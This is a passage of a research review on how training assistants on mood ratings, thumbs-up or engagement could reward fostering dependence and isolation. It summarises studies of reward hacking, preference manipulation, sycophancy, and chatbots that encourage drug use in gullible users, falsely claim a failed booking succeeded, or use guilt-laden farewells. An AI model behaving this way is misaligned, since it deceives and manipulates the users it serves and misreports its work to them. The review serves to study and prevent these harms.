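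The contrast affects the reward indirectly, through how often people use the assistant. A person who has lost patience with a friend's clumsy sympathy will take the next upset to the assistant, which has another chance to relieve it. If the developer adds up relief over a user's conversations, more visits mean more reward. If the developer averages over conversations instead, frequent users still supply more of the data. Someone who chats every evening contributes about thirty conversations a month, compared with about four for someone who chats weekly, so training fits the daily user's tastes more closely.

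An assistant rewarded for improving users' mood can earn more from isolated users than from supported ones, because the reward comes mostly from relieving distress. Suppose a user with good friends arrives with a mood score of 65 and leaves with 70, while an isolated user arrives with 45 and leaves with 60. The assistant earns 5 from the first user and 15 from the second, even though the second leaves in a lower mood than the first had on arrival.

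If the isolated user's score falls back to 45 before each new chat, the assistant earns 150 points over ten evenings while the user ends up where they began, because the reward counts the rises during chats but not the falls between them. A reward for the change from one fortnightly questionnaire to the next doesn't have this flaw, because the changes add up to the last score minus the first.

However, the assistant can gain from users' low starting points only if its behaviour affects them and the developer's method gives it credit for that effect. If the developer subtracts the average score of the replies to a message, the isolated user's low mood gives no reply an advantage over the others.

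### Replies, conversations and months of use

The simplest method scores each reply by itself, using a model that predicts ratings. A suggestion to ring a friend scores lower than a comforting reply whenever the model predicts that the suggestion will bring less relief. The score does not depend on whether the user still has that friend months later, so this method neither rewards nor penalises isolation.

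If the developer scores whole conversations, every reply shares the credit for the final rating. The model can then be rewarded for asking a question that hurts at first but brings relief twenty minutes later, as a good counsellor might. It can also be rewarded for keeping the user in the conversation until they feel better, because it can no longer raise the rating once they leave to phone someone. It can't lower the opening rating, though, because the user gives it before the model writes anything.

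That protection disappears if the developer scores the assistant over months of use, because a user's mood at the start of the tenth conversation depends partly on the first nine. If the assistant encourages someone to repair a friendship in March, it can be rewarded for their better mood in May. But if the reward is the sum of mood changes during chats, the assistant can also be rewarded for leaving them lonelier, because they will chat more often and start in a worse mood, which leaves more room for improvement. The exact form of the reward determines whether the incentive to support friendships or to undermine them is stronger.

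### Choosing between versions

Similar pressure arises when a company chooses between finished versions by how users respond. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of selection for Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. The company changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. In each of eight rounds, AI agents analysed recent conversations and wrote up to three new prompts, which then went through clinical review. The company tested these alongside the current prompt on real users for about 48 hours. It ruled out any that did worse on checks for safety and sycophancy, and kept whichever of the rest brought the most people back the next day.

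Seven of the eight rounds produced a new winner. Only two of those winners had a statistically clear lead, but the small leads added up. After correcting for the part of the winners' leads that was due to luck, Zhu and colleagues estimated the total gain in next-day return at about 13%. So a company can change a chatbot's behaviour considerably by repeatedly selecting winners, even when each choice rests on noisy data.

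Zhu and colleagues say they used return visits rather than the PHQ-9 depression scale because software logs visits automatically, whereas questionnaires burden users and miss those who drop out. They also report that heavier use of Ash was associated with improvement on the PHQ-9. But people who are getting better may be more willing to keep using the app, so the association does not show that a prompt that brings people back also makes them better.

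The practice extends beyond mental-health apps. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system in which developers test every model update against the existing model on live users. Their main measures of success are engagement breadth (how many users take part) and engagement depth (how much they do).

Suppose a company gives two versions of an assistant to 100 people each for a year, then compares the average change in mood per chat. Version A's users all still have good friends, and their mood rises from 65 to 70 during a chat, a gain of 5. Version B has left 20 of its users isolated. Their mood rises from 45 to 60, a gain of 15, while the other 80 gain 5, like version A's users. Version B therefore has the higher average gain, (80 × 5 + 20 × 15) / 100 = 7, even though its users' average mood is lower both before a chat (61 against 65) and after it (68 against 70).

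A two-day test with new users would miss this, since people don't lose their friends in two days. But selection among versions can pick up long-term effects that each version's training leaves out. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with very simple learners. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its readers more predictable. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present when a behaviour would raise performance, and hidden when the learner behaves as if the incentive were absent. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive.

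The test by Krueger and colleagues was a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. A learner that cooperates loses half a point immediately and gains one point in the next round. A learner that adjusts only to the current round's points should therefore not cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did. Krueger and colleagues then ran many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations the learners often cooperated, although the scoring had not changed.

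This happened even when selection followed every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner which cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and so already has the extra point when it is scored. Similarly, if version B of an assistant had been in use for months, a two-day comparison could favour it because its users would already be arriving in low spirits. The game contains no people and each learner has only one adjustable number, so it can't show how strong the effect would be in practice. In a simulated news service, adding the same kind of selection made readers' interests drift faster and further, but the researchers had designed the simulation so that interests would tend to drift.

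### Why the model needs no intention

A model could come to displace people's friends and family without representing that outcome. Suppose that, over a million conversations, replies ending with "I'm here whenever you need me" score slightly higher than replies ending with "Would your sister still be up?" Training would make the first kind more common, even if the score doesn't account for the user's relationship with their sister and nobody at the company has considered the effect on it.

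Reward hacking is when an AI system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in a way that serves its short-term reward at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. The paper's examples of such rewards are longer conversations, more disclosure and better ratings. Mood at the end of a chat would be another. Like the robot, an assistant that left someone lonelier and then cheered them up every evening would be rewarded for relieving a problem it had caused.

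The same paper suggests that social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it. People can learn to recognise a romance scammer, who has a plan and wants money, but an unplanned effect that builds up over months of pleasant conversation is much harder to spot.

The paper's broader proposal, socioaffective alignment, is that developers should consider how an assistant and its user change each other. Alignment is usually understood as making an AI serve a person's goals, which are treated as fixed. In a long relationship, the assistant may change both what the person wants and how they judge what they get. If so, a rating of 8 after a year of nightly conversations comes from someone those conversations have partly shaped, and it isn't directly comparable with the 8 they gave in the first week.

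### If the learner is short-sighted

An assistant trained on single replies gains nothing from isolating anyone. If a user loses a friend in June, no reply from March is rewarded for it. This rules out isolation as a strategy, but isolation could still be a side effect of replies that are rewarded immediately. Krueger and colleagues note in a footnote that hiding the incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally.

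Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give clickbait as an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A recommender that looks only one step ahead always shows clickbait because it brings the most immediate reward. Users then grow disillusioned and value the recommendations less, but the recommender doesn't account for this because it happens after that step. A system that planned further ahead would avoid clickbait. Comfort from an AI assistant could work in the same way if it leads a user to put off calling a friend, since the user would feel better that night but have a weaker friendship a year later.

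How much harm this does depends on how often the most comforting reply is also an isolating one. If comforting replies usually send people back to their friends in better spirits, short-sighted training may do little damage, and some of the replies it rewards will help. The sceptic also has to assume that the whole process is short-sighted. If a company trains on single replies but chooses between versions using scores from long-standing users, later effects still influence which version it chooses.

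### If the learner is far-sighted

Training an assistant with a longer horizon, so that rewards further in the future count, could lead it to protect its users' friendships if lonely people eventually report feeling worse. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But they also show that a longer horizon gives a system more reason to change the person who gives the rewards.

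In their model, a person at time t has a cognitive state θₜ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant takes an action aₜ, and the person judges it as they are at that moment. In simplified form, the total reward over a horizon of H steps is

R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + … + R(a_H, θ_H).

Each action also helps to determine the person's next cognitive state. The assistant can therefore raise the total reward by doing things the person values, or by moving them into a state in which they give higher ratings. This applies to wellbeing ratings that users give as they go along. Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing, so their definition doesn't involve intention.

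In one example, a man called Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first time a system shows him one, the reward is −100. But seeing it makes him a believer, and the reward for each one after that is +100. The total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three, so a system that maximises total reward over more than two steps will convert Bob, although he would have objected at the start.

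If changing a person lowers their ratings by a one-time total of C points but makes each weekly rating g points higher, the assistant comes out ahead after C/g weeks. For example, an assistant might persuade a user that old friends are more trouble than they are worth. Guilt and arguments lower the user's ratings by 20 points in total, but each weekly rating is also 1 point higher than before because the user has fewer let-downs to report. Compared with leaving the friendships alone, the assistant's total reward is 10 points lower after ten weeks, the same after twenty, and 32 points higher after a year.

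Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple case with two possible cognitive states, predictable effects and a change that can't be reversed. If the average reward in the new state is higher than the best average available without the change, then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the change. The theorem assumes perfect optimisation, and real training falls far short of that. The same reasoning also gives a far-sighted assistant a reason to keep people connected to their friends if losing those friends would lead them to give lower ratings.

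The objection therefore depends on how people who have lost touch with others eventually answer the question. A longer horizon helps with those who become miserable and say so, but not with someone like the man who no longer phones his sister and is cheerful about it, because his ratings never fall. If he also stops reporting the ordinary disappointments of friendship, his ratings may even rise, and a longer horizon then increases the reward for having changed him.

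Judging the assistant by what the person wanted at the outset would not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them. They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count when a person's preferences change, and conclude that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system may do little or nothing.

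An assistant that optimises for long-term wellbeing would also be hard to build. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit-assignment problem, in which feedback becomes sparse and noisy as the horizon grows and training drifts toward whatever signal is plentiful. Even if a user's loneliness lowers a score in October, the training method has to connect that score with a few replies from April, and the user's relief at the end of each chat is much easier to learn from.

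## What models have learned from training on user approval

Of the five premises, the one with the most direct experimental support is that training can find and keep behaviours that please users while harming them. In 2024 Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In 2025 Meta and OpenAI each described training a model on reactions from real users, and each got behaviour it hadn't wanted.

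### Thumbs up from simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been safety-trained. The chatbot talked with simulated users, and a second language model gave each conversation a thumbs up or down on the user's behalf. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

In one setting, therapy-talk, users describe a temptation such as drugs, violence or theft, say how much they want to give in, and approve of replies that encourage them. The original chatbot almost never did. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging users to give in and sometimes advising them how. The researchers were surprised that this behaviour emerged so easily, because their method discovers new behaviour only by sampling replies at random, and safety training had made harmful replies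 rare.

Many real people would rather hear a hard truth from a therapist, so the researchers also tried a mixed population. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whom the researchers call "gameable", still rewarded encouragement. The chatbot could tell the two groups apart by a short description of each user. For gameable users, the researchers had a language model write descriptions implying that the person was "gullible/overdependent on the chatbot therapist". The other descriptions implied an independent person who made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while advising everyone else properly.

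Training on user approval rewards a chatbot for telling users apart. Suppose that 20 users in 1,000 approve only of encouragement and the other 980 only of sound advice. A chatbot that encourages everyone gets 20 thumbs up, one that gives everyone sound advice gets 980, and one that distinguishes the two groups gets all 1,000. The result held even when the description didn't call anyone gullible, so any cue associated with generous ratings may be enough.

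The experiment is evidence that training on user approval can teach a model to exploit people who are already dependent, but it did not test whether such a model makes people dependent. The researchers wrote the dependence into the users' descriptions, and each therapy-talk conversation was a single exchange, too short for a simulated user to become attached to the chatbot or lose a friend.

Another of their settings, action-advice, is closer to displacement. The user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The user then decides, and the outcome affects their later ratings. Simulated users who go ahead have a good time. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic, but it shows that training can reinforce a reply that raises ratings through what the user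 does away from the chat. Talking someone out of visiting a friend could raise ratings in the same way. These conversations lasted only two exchanges, though. When the researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, it became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm, so they could not properly test a model trained to maximize ratings further ahead.

The researchers also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing. The researchers point out that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. Even so, a developer couldn't rely on these explanations to reveal the problem, because they read like concern for the user.

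All of these results come from small models and users simulated by language models. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, but the largest of these, at 27 billion parameters, is still small compared with the models behind today's assistants. Williams and colleagues reply that the simulated users need not be typical, as long as a small minority of real people would rate replies the same way. That seems plausible for replies about drugs. Probably far more than 2% of people would approve of a comforting reply that happens to keep someone from calling a friend, because most would see nothing wrong with it.

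### Safeguards in the same experiments

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the chatbot safe while still training it on approval. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round, but this did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data.

The other safeguard was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and throw out those in which the chatbot had behaved badly. This often reduced the harm, but none of the versions tested worked well in every setting. In therapy-talk, the judge caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce harmful replies from the borderline ones that got through.

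In a flight-booking setting, the judge made the behaviour harder to spot. The booking tool failed, and users gave poor ratings when told about the error. Without a judge, the chatbot learned to claim it had booked the flight. Adding a judge led it to raise doubts about the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

A judge would find fostered dependence even harder to recognize than encouragement to take drugs, which is bad in any single transcript. Saying "I'm here whenever you need me" once is kind, and it becomes a problem only if the assistant gradually replaces other people. Standard tests may also miss this dependence. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the difference disappeared altogether when only 2% of users were gameable. Adding safety data improved the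 scores but didn't make therapy-talk much safer.

More recent work varies the kind of simulated user. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) includes an experiment that repeatedly updates a model on feedback from users who want nothing harmful, offer a sentence or two of praise, and accept refusals without complaint. This kind of set-up can test whether approval alone makes a model worse, even when no one rewards bad advice.

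Simulated users are also becoming more specific. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator that predicts how users will react, including the comments they would write, and uses it to guide training. Its predictions kept improving as the researchers lengthened each user's history from 10 to 150 past engagements. A similar simulator for mood ratings would provide much more information about users than the short descriptions in therapy-talk, including signs of who is lonely.

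### Hearts from Meta's users

Meta has trained a model using the hearts that people can leave on its chatbot's replies, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers trained another model to predict which replies would get one, then used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

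The study compared three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to the heart reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a heart weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. If the starting rate was close to the average, the larger increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the heavier weight.

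When the researchers optimized too strongly for the heart reward, the model began adding farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so the model had learned to say goodbye. This is a mild form of reward hacking, and it encourages people to leave rather than keep talking. A wellbeing question at the end of a chat might similarly reward a warm goodbye, which would not harm users' friendships.

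Users left hearts mostly in a few areas, including what Han and colleagues call "AI bonding", so a small number of emotional conversations can have a large effect on the reward. People seldom leave a heart on a refusal, even when refusing is right, and the reward model learned to score refusals lower. Filtering the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to compensate. But a safety reward that penalises dangerous content isn't designed to penalise a warm reply that makes someone less likely to call a relative.

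Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They treat this as a sign of long-term satisfaction, though return visits can equally reflect attachment.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of a widely used assistant becoming sycophantic after a change in its rewards. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked like an improvement when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

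OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them into impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. An assistant like that is especially bad for someone who is furious with a friend, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. Adding a wellbeing question to the user trial might not have helped, since people who enjoy being agreed with may well report feeling better.

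OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had changed the system prompt, which softened the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The quick reversal limits what anyone can learn about dependence from the episode.

It is also hard to say how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not compare the update with and without the new reward. Meta's experiment is better evidence on that point, because its three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. The GPT-4o case also shows that a large company released the resulting model despite having several other rewards and a review process in place.

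### What Claude users rate highly

The best evidence on what users approve of in everyday conversations comes from Sharma and colleagues, who had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. They measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what the person went on to think or do.

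Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Milder cases were more common, especially in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which had moderate or severe potential for harm. In some of the worst, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave, with little attempt to find out what the user valued. An assistant that regularly gave such advice could cause people to lose relationships even if they never became dependent on it.

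Disempowerment potential and dependence are different. A widower may depend on his nightly conversations with an assistant, but they have little disempowerment potential if the assistant tells him the truth and leaves his decisions to him. A woman who asks just once whether her brother is a narcissist, and gets a confident yes, isn't dependent on the assistant, but her conversation has high disempowerment potential.

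Sharma and colleagues treat attachment and dependency as "amplifying factors", conditions that might make disempowerment more likely but are not themselves disempowerment. Consistent with this, the more attached or dependent the user seemed, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This is only a correlation, and it could arise because people in crisis both rely on an assistant and ask it riskier questions.

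The researchers also looked more closely at about 3,850 conversations in which users seemed moderately or severely dependent. Most of these users had some human support, and the assistant filled the gaps. About a quarter had no working support, because the people they might have turned to were absent, estranged or unwelcome. Some dismissed therapy or family as useless and told Claude it was the only one who understood them. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't see whether people lost that support before or after they began to rely on Claude.

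The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and the conversation showed signs of regret, but it stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't realize it was false. Losing touch with friends is more like adopting a false belief, since someone who thinks their friends had become tiresome sees nothing to regret.

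This comparison covers distorted beliefs, judgements and actions, but not attachment or dependency, so it doesn't show whether people give higher ratings to conversations that make them more dependent. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply.

Developers don't have to train on raw ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would prefer. Anthropic had trained it to favour replies that are helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and let the preference model choose from increasingly large samples of the answers. The share of disempowering replies hardly rose or fell as the samples grew, whereas it would have fallen if the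 preference model discouraged them.

That is probably a better result than thumbs-up ratings would have produced, but it means the preference model didn't protect users either. The prompts were artificial and the grader that labelled the replies was inconsistent, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

### How companion apps hold on to people

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, extra purchases and advertising, so they gain directly when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, counted how often the apps use the manipulative farewells mentioned earlier. In 1,200 conversations, GPT-4o played the user, chatted briefly with a popular companion app and said goodbye. The app tried to keep the user from leaving in 37% of these farewells, sometimes by hinting at something the user would miss.

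In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies led to as much as 14 times more engagement after the goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The replies also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, and these effects were strongest when the messages were needy or coercive.

Wellbeing ratings have an advantage over time spent as a reward. Rewarding an assistant for time would encourage it to make people feel guilty about leaving. An assistant rewarded for people's mood at the end would probably learn not to do this, since people who stay because they are annoyed are unlikely to report feeling better. It would still use gentler ways of keeping people in the conversation, because people like them.

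Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, give examples of both kinds. They interviewed 16 young adults with current or past romantic relationships with an AI, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. The researchers group several of the AI's habits under "fostering co-dependency": asking to be looked after, promising always to be there, and repeatedly ending messages with a question. When one woman worried that she would still be single at college, her Replika companion told her that she would meet plenty of people, and added "you have me". She said that this was when it began to seem more like a person than a tool. Later, when she wanted to go out and talk to people, the companion agreed that she should and reminded her that it was always there until then. Although neither reply told her to stay at home, users would probably report a good mood after either one.

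Some participants used general-purpose assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a man dating a ChatGPT persona mentioned that he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would "stop talking to me altogether" once his life got better, and he found himself asking what was wrong.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that the systems "are designed to hold onto users tightly", but their interviews can't establish that, because the same sentence from a companion can have several origins. The company may have asked for it in the system prompt. Training on ratings or return visits may have made it more common. The model may have picked it up from the many love stories in its original training text, or the user may have set up an insecure character. In the study's most alarming case, a companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to end the relationship, but another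 user had created that companion and based it on a mentally ill character in a book.

Some features clearly come from the company rather than from training. One participant's AI boyfriend would block her after an argument, and winning him back used up her free messages, after which she had to pay. The company created the paywall, but it is less clear whether anyone planned the arguments.

Whether a behavior comes from an instruction or from training affects the remedy. A company can delete an instruction to beg users to stay, and a regulator can ask to see it, but a habit produced by training may not be written down anywhere and may return in the next model if the reward stays the same. Telling the two apart requires comparing a model before and after training while keeping its instructions fixed. Williams and colleagues made this kind of comparison with simulated users. The farewell audit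 and the interviews could not, because they covered only finished products.

### Training on wellbeing itself

These models learned from thumbs and hearts rather than wellbeing scores. Such ratings record whether someone liked a reply, and a person can like a reply that leaves them miserable or dislike one that helps.

*RLVER* (2025), which trains a model to be more empathetic, comes closest to using a wellbeing reward. A simulated user has an emotion score from 0 to 100 that changes after every reply, and the reward is the final score divided by 100. The simplest wellbeing reward would also measure mood at the end of a conversation, but here the user is simulated.

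*RLVER* takes the score from the simulation instead of from a separately trained predictor, partly to guard against reward hacking. That may stop a model from exploiting a predictor's quirks, but because the score covers only the chat, a model could still earn reward by comforting someone in a way that leads them to lose their friends.

The missing experiment would repeatedly train a model on wellbeing scores from real people while tracking their other relationships. Researchers would start with two copies of one model, train one on the scores and the other on something else, such as written standards for good replies, and randomly assign people to use one or the other for months. They would then compare how distressed the two groups are without the assistant, how often they see their friends and whom they would call in a crisis. Williams and colleagues avoided real users because repeatedly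 releasing and retraining a model is expensive and because exposing people to harmful advice may be unethical. The ethical problem would be smaller with a model that is merely comforting, but it would remain because the study would test whether some participants lose their friends.

Researchers could start by simulating users who each have a sister and two friends. They could let those ties weaken when the user stops calling, train a model on the user's mood, and see whether the calls fall off. This would show whether a model can learn to foster dependence when doing so is rewarded. But the designers would have to decide how fast a neglected friendship fades and how much the user minds, and nobody yet knows either for real users.

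## Trials of whether dependence and wellbeing grow with use

Several research groups have had people talk with chatbots for fifteen minutes to four weeks and asked the participants how they felt. None trained a model on the answers, but the results suggest which behaviours a wellbeing reward would favour. The trial by Kirk and colleagues, at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, is the most informative because the researchers controlled how strongly the model sought a relationship with each person.

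### Setting the degree of relationship-seeking

The obvious way to make a model warm or cold is to instruct it in the system prompt, but users can talk a model out of such instructions. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead, which acts on the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. From these they worked out a single list of numbers, v, to add at one of the middle layers. Adding v makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes relationship-avoiding replies more likely. During a conversation, an activation a becomes

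a + λv,

where λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as it normally would. At +1 its replies contain jokes, simulated emotion and signs of investment in the user, and at −1 they are formal and distant.

When test messages asked the model to talk like a close friend or act more like a tool, strongly steered versions barely changed, while models given only instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. But the vector also affected sycophancy. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at the coldest setting the researchers tried to 89% at the warmest. The trial used a narrower range, but people may still have been responding partly to agreement rather than warmth.

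In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up for a 5-to-10-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five doses from −1 to +1, a set of topics (either emotional and personal matters or UK policy) and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes. About 91% of those who began the conversations were still taking part on the last day, and dropout was similar at every dose. Another 1,506 people took part in a separate single-session trial, and about 87% of them returned for a survey about a month later. Kirk and colleagues randomized people within each trial but not between the two, so comparisons between one session and a month of use are less reliable.

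Most of the reported effects are differences between the two warm doses taken together and the two cold ones. An effect of 6 points is therefore the gap between a model made warm and one made cold. The gap between a warm model and an ordinary assistant is probably smaller.

### Liking fell as attachment grew

After every conversation, people rated how engaging the model was from 0 to 100. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Ratings fell by about 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by about 0.19 for the cold ones, so people were tiring of the warmth and getting used to doing without it. People rated the warm and cold versions similarly helpful throughout.

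A developer who compared the two kinds of model on new users would see a lead nearly three times as large as the lead left after twenty sessions.

Attachment increased over the same month. Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". People with warm versions scored 6 points higher on average. Sadness grew by nearly 2 points a week across all groups, and somewhat faster with warmer models. Over time, people felt less understood by the AI. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with human relationships, in which the early excitement also fades but a healthy bond deepens.

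At the end of the month, people who had used warm versions rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjustment for their initial answers. Talking about emotional topics instead of politics raised this rating by 7.5 points, so the topic mattered at least as much as the model's warmth. A single session with a warm model had no detectable effect on the rating a month later.

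The researchers also measured attachment without relying on self-reports. They told participants that the servers were about to shut down, and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing immediately. The pay was the same either way, so people who said goodbye gave up some of their own time. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and the odds of a goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session. But people with the coldest version also said goodbye unusually often, and the warm and cold groups did not differ overall. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness.

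Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a dose of 0.5, and the strongest dose put some people off. Commercial models may be heading toward that peak. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score relationship-seeking in replies to 100 test prompts from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The scores rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 scored about the same as the steered Llama at a dose of 0.28, roughly halfway between its normal behaviour and the dose that made people most attached. The trend could come from training on what users like, but the scores don't establish the cause, and they don't cover models released in 2026.

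The researchers also fitted a line to each participant's ratings over time, because averages could hide people who came to want the AI more while liking it less. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging participants found the AI, and wanting by how sad they were when the week's conversations ended. Liking and wanting both rose in 45% of participants and both fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which addiction researchers regard as a warning sign.

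Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person showed this last pattern for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Together with the odds ratio they report, this implies that roughly 25% of people with warm models showed the pattern, against 21% with cold ones, so most people who showed it with a warm model would have shown it with a cold one too. The difference was larger between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model and people who discussed politics with a cold one. Roughly 27% of the first group showed the pattern, against 18% of the second, or one extra case for every 11 people.

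The pattern only loosely indicates emotional dependence. It depends on whether each line slopes up or down, not on how steeply, and sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI permanently. They were also earning £12 an hour and may have been sorry that pleasant work was ending. A better test would withdraw the AI halfway through and measure how people coped with a bad day.

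### Mood after a chat and health after a month

Warmth improved people's mood after a conversation but not their health over the month, which is the finding that matters most for a wellbeing reward. Participants with emotional topics rated their mood before and after each conversation. Those with warm versions ended about 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than those with cold versions, after adjusting for how they felt beforehand. The benefit faded with use. Mood after a chat with a warm version fell by 0.12 points per session, or about 2.3 points over the month, while the decline with cold versions was too small to distinguish from no change.

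Everyone also filled in four standard questionnaires at the start and end of the month: WHO-5, a short scale of depression and anxiety, a loneliness scale and the Lubben scale of social ties. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. At the end of the month, the warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, and either result could easily be due to chance. The margin of error for emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05. On a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 20 points, 0.05 would be one point.

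A reward for mood at the end of each chat would therefore push a model toward relationship-seeking, while a reward based on a monthly questionnaire would push it little in either direction. This is only a limited advantage for the questionnaire, because it would not have discouraged warmth either. People with the warm versions were sadder at parting and wanted more AI companionship, but their monthly scores were no lower. If a developer combined the questionnaire with a reward for likeable replies, the likeability reward would determine the direction, and it would favour the warm versions, which scored about 5 points higher on likeability.

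A popular assistant also has far more users than a trial. With a hundred times as many participants, the margin of error would shrink tenfold, to about 0.005 standard deviations. Training on a monthly score could then respond to effects too small for Kirk and colleagues to detect, and nobody knows whether those effects favour warm models or cold ones.

The topic of conversation did affect emotional health. People who spent the month discussing feelings and personal problems ended it 0.06 standard deviations below those who had debated UK policy. They were no worse off than people who had only one session, while the policy debaters were slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations may have deprived people of a benefit without directly harming them. If a developer rewarded an assistant for higher monthly scores, it might steer people away from their troubles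 and toward the news, which could be wrong for someone who badly needs to talk.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

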